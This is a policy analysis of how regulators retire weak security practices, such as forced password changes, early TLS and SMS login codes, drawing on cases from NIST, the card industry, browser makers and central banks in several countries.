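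NIST adopted this view in two steps. In 2017 it advised organisations against scheduled password changes, and since July 2025 it has said that they "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". In NIST's guidelines "should not" discourages a practice and "shall not" forbids it, so the practice moved from deprecated to disallowed. The revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 public comments, according to NIST (2025).

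The 2025 guidelines also set requirements alongside the practice they retire. A service must force a password change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. It must check each new password against a list of common and leaked ones, and require at least 15 characters where the password is the only login check. It may no longer require a mixture of letters, digits and symbols.

Other rulebooks have been slower to change. The 2022 version of the card industry's security standard still lets firms comply by forcing password changes. Where a password is the only check on an account, a firm must either have it changed every 90 days or continually assess how risky the account's activity looks. A firm that also wants to follow NIST can choose the assessment or add a second check. Some websites still tell customers to pick a new password every month or two.

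### Whether the practice would fade without an order

When regulators assess the benefit of a retirement mandate, they should count only the harm that would have continued without it. If firms are already abandoning a practice, a mandate ends it a few years sooner, and the regulator should compare the losses avoided in those years with the extra cost of moving early. That extra cost excludes anything firms would have spent later anyway.

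Suppose a practice causes losses of 40 million in its first year. Without a ban, the losses shrink by a fixed percentage each year as firms drop the practice. A ban would take two years to take effect and would then end the losses, at an extra cost of 100 million.

| Yearly fall without a ban | Total losses without a ban | Losses before the ban takes effect | Losses avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
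| 20% | 200 million | 72 million | 128 million | 28 million |
| 23.4% | 171 million | 71 million | 100 million | 0 |
| 50% | 80 million | 60 million | 20 million | –80 million |

In general, if first-year losses are *L*, each later year's losses are a share *r* of the previous year's, and the ban takes *T* years to take effect, the ban avoids losses of *L* × *r*^*T* / (1 – *r*). If losses fall by 20 percent a year, *r* is 0.8, and the formula gives 40 × 0.64 / 0.2, or 128 million.

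The decision is more sensitive to assumptions than the first row suggests. The ban is worth its cost if losses would fall by 20 percent a year without it, but not if they would fall by 24 percent, and few regulators could tell in advance which rate to expect. The example also assumes that the new control works perfectly. If it stopped only as much extra fraud as phone prompts did against Google's targeted attackers, the ban would prevent 58 percent of the remaining losses, or about 75 million, which is less than it would cost.

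Correcting other errors strengthens the case for acting. A steady percentage fall assumes that the last users give up the practice as readily as the first, and they often don't. Three years after browsers had rejected SHA-1 certificates, about one in six SSH servers still used SHA-1. Suppose that losses halve each year but stop falling at 5 million a year. Over twenty years, the ban would then avoid losses of 95 million, compared with 20 million if losses kept halving.

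Growth in the better practice is a poor measure of how fast the old one is declining. Meyer and colleagues report that use of a second login check grew by more than 400 percent between 2019 and 2022, but SMS codes also count as a second check. A regulator needs at least two measurements of the old practice, taken at different times. It should also ask who pays for the losses, since a firm that can pass them on to its customers has less reason to change.

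In the example with a 20 percent fall, waiting a year to take a second measurement before ordering the ban reduces the losses avoided from 128 million to 102 million, so the net benefit drops from 28 million to about 2 million. But if the true rate is 50 percent, waiting avoids a net loss of 80 million. If these are the only two rates the regulator considers possible, and the extra cost stays the same, it should order the ban at once if it is at least 76 percent sure that the rate is 20 percent, and otherwise measure first.

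### Why removal gets overlooked

Regulators may add requirements because they don't think of removing one. In 2021 Gabrielle Adams and three colleagues published experiments in *Nature*, titled *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*. They asked people to improve designs, essays, recipes, travel plans and miniature-golf holes, as they recount in UVA Batten School's *We instinctively add on new features and fixes*. In one task, participants had to steady a Lego structure. According to UVA Darden, the business school at the researchers' university, 59 percent added bricks when they could have removed one, compared with 39 percent when the instructions mentioned that removing bricks was free.

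Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. The entry *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a successful one from 2022, in which participants thought of 1,155 things to add and 297 to take away. Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, examined how much the tasks' wording had shaped the original result. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, ran the Lego task and a pattern task with 55 adults in Sweden and the United States. They found no preference for adding in the neutral version of the pattern task. In the Lego task, a preference appeared only when they grouped people who both added and removed bricks with those who only added. Swedish participants removed things more often than American participants.

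So the tendency seems real but varies with the task, and none of these experiments involved regulators. Officials also have other reasons to prefer adding a requirement to removing one. Adams suggested in an interview with the University of Virginia that an addition is easier to point to as one's own contribution and may earn more praise. An official who abolishes a check also risks being blamed for the next fraud it might have caught.

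A single reminder made a large difference in the Lego study, which suggests an easy remedy. A regulator could require every proposal for a new control to list the existing controls it might replace and give a reason for keeping each one.

### The case for adding instead

An old rule may also be worth keeping because it has benefits that nobody has written down, or because its replacement leaves a gap. The University of North Carolina suspended any account whose holder failed to make a required password change, which would have closed abandoned accounts. If it dropped the rule, it would need another way to find them. Under NIST's replacement, a service must force a change when it has evidence of theft, but an undetected thief can keep using the same password for years.

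The substitute may also fail. In the 2018 data, phone prompts stopped more phishing and targeted attacks than SMS codes did, and a regulator might reasonably have ordered everyone to switch to them. Attackers have since worn users down by sending repeated requests until someone approves one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts a prompt that the user only has to approve. The user must now also transfer a code from one device to the other, which shows that the person approving the login is the person making it.

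Some people cannot use the substitute at all, and what happens to them can decide whether a ban helps. Suppose a service replaces SMS codes with phone prompts, and customers who cannot receive prompts answer a question about their last login location. In Google's figures, SMS codes fail against bulk phishing 4 percent of the time, prompts 1 percent and the location question 90 percent. By a rough calculation, the ban would increase successful phishing if more than about 3.4 percent of customers ended up with the question.

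These are strong arguments for keeping a weak practice that adds a layer to other protections, and for testing its substitute thoroughly before removing anything. They are weaker when the practice can be used instead of a stronger one. A bank that keeps SMS codes as a fallback for every customer gives attackers the same easy route into every account, including those of customers who have switched to something better.

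Google kept weak checks without this problem. Doerfler and colleagues describe a system that chose the strongest check the account's owner should be able to pass, and offered a weak one only if the account had nothing better. Someone who failed a check could not switch to a weaker kind. Customers with no phone on file could still get in, and the weak check exposed only their accounts. Some legitimate users who failed the stronger check stayed locked out until they could get back to a familiar device or network. A regulator can impose the same condition by banning the weak practice on any account that has a stronger one and allowing it on the rest until their owners have something better.

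## Setting the dates and the exemptions

A retirement mandate needs a last date for using the old practice, and usually some exemptions for organisations that cannot meet it. The payment card industry had trouble with both when it retired SSL and early TLS. In April 2015 the PCI Security Standards Council gave businesses fourteen months to stop relying on the old protocols, and eight months later it gave them two more years. Browser makers later set a date for removing early TLS from the web and postponed it too.

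### Why the card industry moved its deadline

Under the council's April 2015 standard, businesses could not count SSL or early TLS as a security control after 30 June 2016. In December 2015 the council moved the date to 30 June 2018. Its general manager, Stephen Orfei, said in a press release (PCI Security Standards Council, 2015) that, according to early feedback, the change would be technically simple, "and it was, but in the field a lot of ...". He did not want merchants to turn customers away, and he noted that they were already dealing with the end of SHA-1 certificates and the American switch to chip cards. The council's chief technology officer added that some payment companies served thousands of international customers, all with different configurations.

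This explanation is believable. Changing the settings on one server may be easy, but a payment processor that switches off TLS 1.0 cuts off every merchant whose equipment still needs it, so the processor has to wait for its slowest customers to upgrade. However, the press release includes no estimate of how many businesses would have missed the 2016 date, and some of the feedback to the council came from restaurant and retail trade associations, whose members stood to gain from a delay.

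### How the revised rule worked

Gray (2015), in *Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS*, wrote on the council's blog that under the new rule, businesses could not introduce the old protocols into any system that did not already depend on them. This costs little, because buyers of new equipment can choose a model that supports newer TLS, and it stops the problem from growing. Suppose 10,000 systems use an old protocol and a tenth of them wear out each year. After three years, 10,000 systems will still need converting if owners can replace them with more of the same, but requiring every replacement to use the new protocol would reduce that to about 7,300 without anyone scrapping working equipment.

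Payment processors and other service providers had to offer TLS 1.1 or later by June 2016, the original deadline. A merchant cannot upgrade its end of a connection until the processor supports the new version, so the council set an earlier deadline for service providers than for merchants.

Until the 2018 cutoff, any business still using the old protocols needed a written risk and migration plan. The plan had to list the systems involved and the data they carried, assess the risk, and describe temporary protections. It also had to explain how the business would watch for new attacks and keep the protocols out of new systems. The completion date could be no later than 30 June 2018. To write the plan, a business had to find its old systems, which it needed to do before it could replace them.

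Businesses also needed the plan in order to pass their security scans. Online merchants must have an outside company scan their sites every quarter, and a site fails if it has a flaw that scores 4.0 or more on a ten-point severity scale. Some SSL flaws scored 4.3 and had no fix. A merchant could show its plan to the scanning company, which would record an exception. But a plan is easy to write, and a firm could promise to finish on the last permitted day.

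The rule exempted payment terminals, the card readers at shop tills, if someone could verify that no known attack worked on them. Attacks such as POODLE depend on making a browser send the same secret repeatedly, and card terminals do not normally run a browser. The exemption spared shops from replacing equipment that was not exposed. Shops could get the evidence from the terminal's manufacturer, but they needed fresh verification whenever someone discovered a new flaw.

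Everyone else had to stop by 30 June 2018, though the rule left some leeway. In an interview published by the PCI Security Standards Council (2018) around the deadline, Emma Sutcliffe, one of its directors, said that a business still relying on the old protocols should add other protections and switch as soon as possible. A business could also leave the protocols running if it was not using them to meet a security requirement, so an assessor could not treat finding TLS 1.0 on a server as a violation on that basis alone.

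The one clear fault in the council's schedule was that it gave online shops the same final date as businesses at much lower risk. Gray warned that online shops were the most exposed to attack and should upgrade immediately, so an earlier date would have matched the council's own view of the danger.

### An exemption with no end date

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) still contained the terminal exemption six years after the cutoff. New terminals may not use the old protocols, so the number of exempt terminals should shrink as they wear out. But if a tenth of the remaining terminals wear out each year, more than a third will still be in use after ten years. Service providers that connect to these terminals still need a migration plan, but it no longer has to meet a fixed deadline and need only describe how they will replace the protocols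 "at a future date".

The exemption does end if someone finds an attack that works on the terminals, because shops must then update them immediately. This safeguard is sensible, but it is a poor substitute for an end date, which would have let shops spread the work over several years. Instead, every remaining shop must update at the same time, when criminals already know about the attack.

### The replacement that did not last

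The council accepted TLS 1.1 as the minimum replacement, though it recommended TLS 1.2. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, had already replaced TLS 1.1 with TLS 1.2 in 2008. In March 2021 the IETF published RFC 8996, *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021), which states that systems "MUST NOT" use either version. A business that moved from TLS 1.0 to 1.1 at the 2018 deadline would have had to move again in under three years.

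Both versions use SHA-1 to protect the opening exchange, so an attacker able to perform 2^77 operations could tamper with it. Neither lets the computers choose a stronger hash for their signatures, so businesses could fix this only by switching to a newer version.

Few sites seem to have stopped at TLS 1.1. Netcraft's *Browsers on track to block 850,000 TLS 1.0 sites* (2020) counted only 9,158 sites with TLS 1.1 as their newest version, about 1 percent of those that still lacked TLS 1.2. The low minimum therefore did little damage, but it probably saved few businesses any work. The council could have required TLS 1.2 from the start with little extra work for businesses.

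### How browser makers removed the old versions

In October 2018, the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge announced that they would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in March 2020. In *Removing Old Versions of TLS* (2018), Mozilla acknowledged that it knew of no specific problem with TLS 1.0 that required immediate action. It gave seventeen months' notice because the change would affect many sites.

In *Intent to Deprecate*, a public discussion that Benjamin (2018) opened about Google's plan, browser engineers disagreed about whether site owners would upgrade in time. Rick Byers pointed out that Chrome did not normally make "hopeful deprecations", announcing a removal and hoping that usage would fall. Adam Langley thought TLS was a special case. Most sites run one of a few kinds of server software, so an owner usually just has to install an update, whereas an outdated web feature may be scattered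 through the code of many pages. Daniel Bratell of Opera, another browser maker, was less optimistic. He reasoned that a server without TLS 1.2 had probably gone five to ten years without a proper upgrade, and that its owner might well ignore it for another year.

The browser makers put increasing pressure on these owners. Mozilla scanned the million most popular sites each week and published a list of those without TLS 1.2. The list had just over 8,000 sites in May 2019, according to Mozilla's *TLS 1.0 and 1.1 Removal Update* (2019). Google (2019) announced that Chrome would first show a mild warning and later block the page.

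*Intent to Remove* (Thompson, 2020) reported that use of the old versions fell from 0.68 percent of Chrome page loads in January 2019 to 0.3 percent a year later. More than half of the fall came after Google described the warnings in October 2019, though the approaching deadline may have caused that drop. In March 2020, Netcraft still found more than 850,000 sites without TLS 1.2, including a California tax site. Langley and Bratell were each partly right, because most of the busiest sites had upgraded but many neglected ones had not.

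Then the coronavirus pandemic interrupted the plan. Firefox began blocking the old versions on 10 March 2020, and Google soon delayed its next release of Chrome. An engineer noted in Mozilla's *Remote pref override to re-enable TLS 1.0* that the delay left Firefox as "the only major browser to have TLS 1.0 disabled", and asked to reverse the block. Mozilla did so on 19 March. The public explanation in Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* was that people needed to reach government sites with information about COVID-19. Sophos reported that Microsoft also delayed, citing only "current global circumstances".

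Only 0.3 percent of page loads used the old versions, but people urgently needed some of those pages, so a regulator should find out which services a cutoff would break as well as how many. The engineer's concern shows that browser makers have much less power alone than together. If only one browser blocks a site, visitors can open it in another, so the blocking browser loses users and the site's owner has little reason to upgrade.

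Google resumed the removal in July 2020 with a full-page warning that users could click past. Companies could switch the warning off for their own staff until May 2021. In February 2022 Chrome stopped connecting to these sites at all.

### What happened to usage after each cutoff

A server can support TLS 1.0 without anyone using it, because modern browsers choose a newer version when the server offers one. The table therefore lists use and support separately. The figures for popular sites come from SSL Pulse, a regular survey by the security company Qualys, as reported in Vumetric's *These truly are the end times for TLS 1.0, 1.1* (2020) and The SSL Store's *TLS 1.0 Inches Closer to Full Retirement (Nearly a Decade Later)*. The figures for all web servers come from the internet-scanning service Shodan, as reported in Kopriva's *Old TLS versions* (2021) and *Changes in SSL and TLS support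 in 2024* (2024).

| Date | Chrome page loads using TLS 1.0 or 1.1 | Popular sites supporting TLS 1.0 | All web servers supporting TLS 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 0.68% | – | – |
| October 2019 | over 0.5% | – | – |
| January 2020 | 0.3% | – | – |
| February 2020 | – | 61.5% | – |
| March 2021 | – | – | 50% |
| May 2024 | – | 27.9% | – |
| December 2024 | – | – | about 22% |

Servers kept supporting the old versions long after the main browsers had stopped using them. Support was about the same in March 2021 as six months earlier. Kopriva did not think this a serious problem, since most browsers would not use the old versions unless someone had set them to. Changing a few browsers protected most web users without waiting for millions of server owners to act, but it did less for other software and devices that connect to those servers.

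The effect of the card industry's 2018 cutoff is harder to measure. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, scanned 1,203 websites that took card payments in May 2019, ten months after the deadline. Support for TLS 1.0 was still one of the most common faults. They had no scan from before the deadline for comparison, and some of these sites may have kept TLS 1.0 running without relying on it, which the rule allowed.

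### Long, short and staged notice

| Schedule | Time from first announcement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Card industry's first deadline | 14 months | Replaced six months before it fell due |
| Card industry's revised deadline | 38 months | Took effect, with terminals exempt |
| Browser makers' joint plan | 17 months | Postponed in the pandemic |
| Chrome's full-page warning | 21 months | Took effect |
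| Chrome's complete block | 40 months | Scheduled for February 2022 and carried out |

Short notice gives attackers less time, and it can work where each firm can switch independently. It failed in the card industry because merchants, processors and customers all had to change, and some could not start until others had finished.

Long notice gives firms time to change, but they may not use it. The IETF had recommended TLS 1.2 since 2008, and RFC 8996 treats the years since as enough time to switch. Yet half of all web servers still supported TLS 1.0 when the RFC was published. The RFC itself sets no cutoff date. It acknowledges that some old systems will lose their connections, and leaves operators to weigh that against the security risk when deciding how quickly to act.

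A staged schedule sets several dates, so firms have something to do long before the last one. The card council staged its rule by type of user, starting with new systems and suppliers. Google staged its removal by severity, from a warning visible only to web developers to a complete block. Staging looks like the best of the three, though these cases are weak evidence for it. Both staged schedules ended later than the short one, when fewer people depended on the old protocols, so they might have gone more smoothly even without staging.

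### Does an extension teach firms to wait?

If a regulator extends a deadline, a firm that switched on time has spent money that competitors who waited still have, so next time it may wait too. Suppose delaying an upgrade saves a firm $20,000 if the regulator grants an extension, but costs it $60,000 in rushed work and penalties if the deadline holds. Waiting pays only if the firm thinks an extension is more than 75 percent likely. If penalties are so light that being late costs only $10,000, waiting pays whenever an extension is more than 33 percent likely.

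Firms can also cause an extension by waiting. If most of them are not ready at the deadline, the regulator has to choose between an extension and widespread disruption. Each firm knows this, so it has less reason to prepare if it expects the others to be late. NIST's three-year postponement of its ban on SHA-1 signatures and the card council's two-year postponement both gave firms some reason to doubt the next date.

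The reason for an extension matters as much as its length. The card council extended its deadline because businesses were not ready, and firms can make themselves unready by waiting. Google extended its deadline because of a pandemic, which site owners could not have caused or counted on. It also set a new target and kept blocking the old versions in test releases of Chrome, so that site owners would still notice the problem.

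The case for extending a deadline is that an unworkable one does not make firms safer, and some firms will shut down systems that people need. A reader of Kopriva's 2021 article described a client whose postage meter stopped working after a firewall update interfered with its TLS 1.0 connection. The client got it working again by exempting only the meter from the firewall's inspection, which left the old protocol in use.

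Other firms will comply only on paper, and in the card industry that was easy. Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 deliberate security faults and hired six scanning services to check it. They fixed whatever each service told them to fix, and all six then certified the shop while it still had serious faults. Under the council's guidelines, a site fails automatically if it has certain faults in its TLS setup or certificates, but only one of the six services found all of those faults. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, but four passed the shop anyway.

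The experiment shows that a merchant who could not upgrade in time might still have got a certificate. If the council had kept its 2016 date, some of the apparent compliance would probably have been false. The experiment did not compare different deadlines, so it does not show that tight deadlines cause false compliance.

A regulator can avoid most of this by checking whether firms can meet a deadline before announcing it. The card council learned of the business problems only after it published a deadline. If it had first asked a few processors to switch off TLS 1.0 for a day and count the failed payments, it could have set a realistic date the first time. If some firms still cannot comply, extending the deadline only for them damages its credibility less than extending it for the whole industry.

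### A checklist for drafting the order

1. Scope. Name the practice, the versions and the uses that the order covers, and describe the weakness so that the order can also cover later failures. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Does PCI DSS define which versions of TLS must be used?* defines early TLS as any version vulnerable to a known exploit, including at least 1.0 and 1.1. A description like this saves writing a new order each time, but firms may not know when their version has become vulnerable. The regulator should publish each addition with its own deadline.

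2. First date, for new uses. Set it as early as suppliers can deliver the replacement. Define "new" carefully, and decide whether a shop that replaces a broken terminal with the same model is starting a new use or continuing an old one.

3. Last date, for old uses. Work it out from the slowest organisation that others depend on, and give suppliers an earlier date than their customers. Set earlier dates for the most exposed users, and check what other compulsory upgrades fall in the same period.

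4. Exemptions. State who qualifies, what evidence they need and when the exemption expires. The expiry date can follow the normal life of the equipment. If a new attack could end the exemption early, require the holder to show in advance that it can update or disconnect the equipment quickly.

5. Proof of compliance. Test the system itself where possible, for example by trying to connect with TLS 1.0 and confirming that the server refuses. Test the inspectors too, by giving them systems with known faults, and stop accepting certificates from those who miss them.

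6. Conditions for an extension. Publish them with the original order. They might require a firm to show that it started on time and that something outside its control, such as a supplier's failure, prevented it from finishing. Limit the extension to the firms and systems affected, keep the ban on new uses in force, and set a final day for applications several months before the deadline.

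## Counting the transition costs and who bears them

A bank that gives up SMS codes has to build a replacement, help customers move to it, and find a way to serve those who can't. The bank's accounts show only part of the cost. Shops lose sales when payments fail, customers spend time on hold or travelling to a branch, and some fraud victims lose a refund they would have received under the old system. These costs, and who bears them, depend largely on how the regulator writes the order, and six authorities have each taken a different approach.

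### Six policies on SMS codes

| Authority | Instrument | What it requires | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE central bank | Notice to licensed firms, May 2025 | No SMS or email codes for online card payments, and not as the only check elsewhere | About 10 months, to 31 March 2026 | Large banks switched, but one still offered SMS codes in September 2026 |
| Philippine central bank | Circular under a 2024 anti-scam law | Stronger methods for high-risk transactions at larger firms | 1 year, to 25 June 2026 | About 30% of fintech firms had complied by March 2026; the deadline held |
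| Reserve Bank of India | Directions under the payments law, September 2025 | Two checks, with a free choice of method | About 6 months, to 1 April 2026 | SMS codes remain lawful |
| Singapore's regulator and banking association | Joint announcement, July 2024 | No one-time passwords at login for customers with a digital token | 3 months | Customers without a token could keep using codes |
| Bank of Israel | Demand from its bank supervisors, November 2026 | Banks and card companies must study alternatives | No cutoff date | Too recent to show results |
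| NIST | Guidelines for US federal agencies, 2017 and 2025 | SMS codes allowed on conditions | No cutoff date | Still allowed |

The Emirati order seems narrower than the total ban that newspapers described. OneSpan, which sells login technology, reports in *Learn about the CBUAE's new regulatory requirements* that the notice of 23 May 2025 forbids SMS and email codes as the *sole* check on a financial transaction. Its white paper (OneSpan, 2025) adds that for online card payments the notice forbids them even as a second check. According to Gulf News' *Central bank launches anti-fraud centre amid rising digital scam threats*, the central bank says the rule reduces reliance on single-factor tools, particularly SMS codes, which fits OneSpan's reading better than a total ban.

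Customers had little chance of working this out. They learned of the change in July 2025 from their banks' messages. When asked, the central bank told the newspaper The National that it had issued no official notice specifically about ending the codes. A banker told the same paper, in *Here's why UAE bank customers will no longer receive OTPs*, that the instruction had arrived in May as part of wider guidelines on preventing fraud, which could be consistent with the central bank's reply.

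The large Emirati banks reported good progress. Emirates NBD had moved more than 2.5 million card customers to in-app approval by March 2026, according to Khaleej Times. But *UAE banking explained* (Husain, 17 September 2026) reported that Dubai Islamic Bank customers could still choose an SMS code for an online purchase six months after the deadline. If OneSpan is right about card payments, the notice forbids this use outright, and Husain mentions no exemption.

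The Philippine rule is also milder than its press coverage suggests. In *Circular No. 1213* (2025), Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas says that all the firms it supervises "should limit" authentication methods that outsiders can intercept or talk customers into sharing. Firms with complex electronic services and at least 75 million pesos a month in online transactions "must adopt" something stronger, such as biometrics, a hardware key, or a system that adjusts its checks to the customer's location and behaviour. Ta-asan's *BSP FOLLOWS THROUGH TO GO BEYOND OTPS* reports that in June 2025 a central bank official said banks "can still do OTPs" if they supplemented them.

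By 2026 the central bank was asking larger firms to replace the codes for high-risk transactions, which include most of what a thief would want to do. GMA News' *Why are OTPs being replaced?* lists transfers to other people, card payments, enrolment in digital banking, and changes to a customer's phone number or device. Firms may still text codes for low-risk transactions.

The press reported two deadlines for the Philippine rule, 25 June and 30 June 2026. The circular gives firms one year from the day it took effect, which was fifteen days after its publication in a newspaper, but it doesn't state a calendar date. Fintech News Philippines, citing the central bank's press release, gives 25 June, as does Newsbytes.PH's *BSP deadline for stronger digital banking authentication takes effect* (2026). That date implies the circular was published on 10 June 2025. The 30 June date comes from industry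 sources, including a notice by the e-wallet GCash, and was probably rounded to the end of the month.

About 30 percent of Philippine fintech firms had complied three months before the deadline, according to the head of their trade association, quoted in The Manila Times' *Fintech firms start password phaseout* (2026). The association has 136 corporate members, so if he meant them, about 41 had switched. The share of customers affected could be much larger or smaller. The 30 percent figure may also be too high, because the same article describes GCash as already replacing its codes, while GMA News' *GCash to roll out in-app OTPs starting June 22, 2026* puts the start of its new system three days before the deadline. No later count seems to be public.

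Some Philippine firms asked for more time, but the central bank kept its deadline. Its deputy governor replied that "they have to catch up", according to GMA News' *BSP keeps June 2026 deadline for PH banks*.

India lets banks decide whether to keep SMS codes, but the Reserve Bank of India sets conditions on the two checks they use. For payments made without a physical card, at least one check must be unique to the transaction, and defeating one must not weaken the other. An SMS code can meet the first condition, but meeting the second depends on the other check, since a PIN typed into the same phone that receives the code may not be independent of it. The Reserve Bank's directions don't require banks to publish which methods their customers use, so it's hard to tell whether letting banks choose has reduced the use of SMS codes.

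Singapore retired one-time passwords only for customers who already had a better way to log in. In July 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the country's banking association announced that, within three months, the major retail banks would stop accepting these passwords at login from customers who had activated a digital token, a feature of the bank's app that approves logins. Google applied a similar condition to its own weak checks.

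In its 2016 draft guidelines, NIST labelled SMS codes deprecated and said later editions would not allow them. The final 2017 version instead put them in a new class called "restricted", and the 2025 edition keeps them there. An agency that uses a restricted method must tell users about the risk, offer at least one unrestricted alternative, and keep a plan for moving users off the method if NIST withdraws it. The restricted status is gentler than deprecation because it has no end date. It has lasted nine years, but in that time every agency that followed the rules has had to build an alternative.

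### Building the new system

Much of the cost of a new login system is the same however many customers use it. If a system costs $2 million, a bank with five million customers spends 40 cents on each, and a rural bank with 20,000 customers spends $100. Small Philippine banks made roughly this complaint. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine fintechs race against midyear deadline to axe OTPs* (2026) reported that large commercial banks were generally on track to meet the deadline, while smaller and rural banks objected to the investment needed. The industry set up a shared network for fraud data so that small firms could use information they could not afford to gather alone.

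The 75-million-peso threshold spares the smallest firms this expense, but their customers keep the weaker protection, and fraudsters who find the large banks harder to rob may turn to the small ones. A regulator that sets a threshold should therefore monitor fraud at firms below it, and could lower the threshold once vendors sell a cheap standard product.

Israel's banks and government have been arguing over who should pay for a much smaller investment. Fraudsters there move a victim's phone number to another carrier and receive the codes the bank sends by text. A working group of the Bank of Israel and the communications ministry proposed letting banks look up whether a number had moved in the past few days. If it had, and the payment looked unusual, the bank could demand a stronger check than a text. The ministry wanted banks and card companies to pay for the servers and maintenance. The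 banks refused, and asked for an extra identity check on customers who had switched carrier. The ministry replied that this would discourage switching and so harm competition. NEWSru.co.il's *Banks and the Communications Ministry Argue over How to Prevent SMS Fraud* (2026), summarising a report in the newspaper Israel Hayom, adds that better ways of identifying customers exist but that banks are in no hurry to adopt them because of the cost.

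Each side in that dispute proposed a remedy that someone else would pay for. An order to retire SMS codes would settle it by making the banks pay, which is one reason they might prefer to debate phone numbers.

Giving up SMS codes also saves money, because banks pay carriers to deliver them. At two cents a text, a bank that sends 20 million codes a year would save $400,000. The saving shrinks if the bank still texts customers to remind them to open the app, as some Emirati banks do.

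### Support calls and failed payments

The cost of support depends on how many customers have registered for the new method by the time the old one ends. Commercial Bank of Dubai told Khaleej Times that over 80 percent of its active users had registered for codes in its app, and that all online card payments needing a check now used those codes. So up to a fifth of active users could not have made such a payment until they registered. Many of them may never shop online, but some must have found out at checkout that they needed to register.

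Failed payments are easy to overlook because the bank may not lose anything. If customers make five million online payments in the three months after a switch, and the failure rate rises from 2 percent to 4 percent, an extra 100,000 payments fail. Some customers try again or use another card, and the rest leave, so the shop loses those sales. Neither the Emirati nor the Philippine authorities appear to have published failure rates from around their deadlines. Banks record every declined payment, so a regulator could get this figure by asking them for it.

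Frequent travellers probably gained from the UAE's change from SMS codes to app approval. According to The National, customers abroad had trouble with SMS codes that arrived after they had expired or never arrived, whereas an app works over hotel wi-fi. Travel is often listed among the drawbacks of app approval because the app needs an internet connection, and travellers do lose out if they have a phone signal but no data connection, or if their phone is stolen on the trip.

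### Customers without a smartphone

In November 2026 the Bank of Israel's supervisors told banks and card companies to look at alternatives to SMS codes. NEWSru.co.il's *Bank of Israel Requires Credit Companies to Change How They Confirm Transactions* (2026), relaying a report in the business newspaper The Marker, describes why they can't just copy the European practice of approving payments in a bank's app. According to the article, ultra-Orthodox Jews do not use smartphones, Israeli card companies are separate from the banks, and probably only a small share of the card companies' customers have installed their apps.

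Many ultra-Orthodox Israelis own smartphones, so the claim about smartphones is too sweeping. But the community is about a seventh of the country's population, and many of its members carry a "kosher" phone, a basic handset approved by a rabbinical committee. These phones block the internet, and many also block text messages. Their owners could not install a bank's app without breaking a communal rule, and some already can't receive SMS codes. Texting codes therefore already excludes some people, and a replacement designed for them could serve them better.

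A bank can give customers who cannot use an app a card reader or key-ring device that generates codes without a phone. It can also read the code aloud in an automated call, although a fraudster who has taken over the number will receive the call too. A third option is to send people to a branch, which shifts much of the cost to them. If 50,000 of a bank's million customers cannot use an app, giving each of them a $15 device costs the bank $750,000. If they must confirm payments at a branch instead, and each makes one hour-long trip a month, they spend 600,000 hours a year. Valued at $10 an hour, that time is worth $6 million, eight times the price of the devices. The branch option would still look cheaper in the bank's own accounts, which leave out customers' time, at least if its counters have time to spare.

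Many of these customers would not make the trip. Some would stop paying online, and others would ask a son or neighbour to pay with their card, which creates a new opportunity for theft.

Banks' progress reports tend to leave such people out. Emirates NBD moved 2.5 million customers to its app, all of them "digitally active" card customers. A bank can truthfully report that it has moved all its digitally active customers without mentioning the rest. A regulator should ask for the number of account holders who used the old method in the past year and have no working replacement.

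Political opposition can also stop an order that excludes people. Israeli banks were due to move customers from paper letters to digital ones, but in mid-November 2026 a member of parliament asked the Bank of Israel to freeze the change for the sake of older people and those with few digital skills (Israel National News, *An end to bank letters by mail?*, 2026). On 3 December the supervisors froze it for a year (Sternlicht, *Banking Supervision Freezes the Move to Digital Mail for a Year*, 2026). Banks may keep inviting customers to switch, and the supervisors will review progress at the end of the year-long freeze. Paper letters are not a security control, but the people affected overlap with those who would struggle to replace an SMS code. If the Bank of Israel sets a date for ending the codes, it can expect the same objection, and it would help to have the key-ring devices ready first.

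### Depending on one phone and one app

Once every payment needs approval in an app, customers who lose access to the app cannot pay online. *UAE banks drop SMS OTPs and switch to biometric verification* (Al-Minshawi, 2026) reported in October that Emirati banks had suspended app access for customers who had not completed face and iris checks. Al-Minshawi's longer account in Arabic, *Banks Suspend Apps for Customers Who Have Not Completed "Digital Login" Steps* (2026), adds that these customers could not use any service in the app or confirm electronic payments until they passed the checks. Before the switch, they could still have received a code by text.

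The number of people affected isn't known. A customer with a recent phone could presumably finish the checks in minutes, but a cracked camera, an old handset or a face that the software fails to match would be enough to keep someone out. The same risk arises whenever a customer loses or replaces a phone, because the bank must then use other evidence to decide whether to trust the new one.

A retired practice can also return through account recovery. If a bank lets a customer register a new phone with only a texted code, a thief who controls the customer's number can register their own phone and approve payments in the app. The Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas deals with this by requiring a 24-hour pause on transactions after a customer changes a phone number, email address or registered device. A firm may shorten the pause if it uses strong checks and accepts full responsibility for the risk.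 The pause is cheap to build and gives the real customer a day to notice the fraud, but someone who has just replaced a broken phone may go a day without being able to pay.

Emirati customers have complained of a similar weakness in digital wallets, the phone apps that store a payment card. Al-Minshawi (2026), in *Bank Customers Complain of Having to Bear Fraud Losses through "Digital Wallets"*, describes fraudsters who obtained a verification code sent to the victim's phone, used it to add the victim's card to their own phone, and quickly made a string of purchases. One expert in the article calls the code a gateway to everything that follows. The check on each later purchase, however strong, confirms only that the buyer is holding the phone the fraudster registered.

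### Frauds that a new method does not stop

Whether the change is worth these costs depends on how much fraud it prevents, which varies with the trick used. The table below is based on how each method works, not on measured rates.

| What the fraudster does | SMS code | One-time code shown in the app | Approval inside the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepts the text or takes over the number | Does not stop it | Stops it | Stops it |
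| Persuades the customer to pass on a code | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | No code to pass on, but the customer may approve a payment instead |
| Registers the card or account on another phone | Depends on the check at registration | Depends on the check at registration | Depends on the check at registration |
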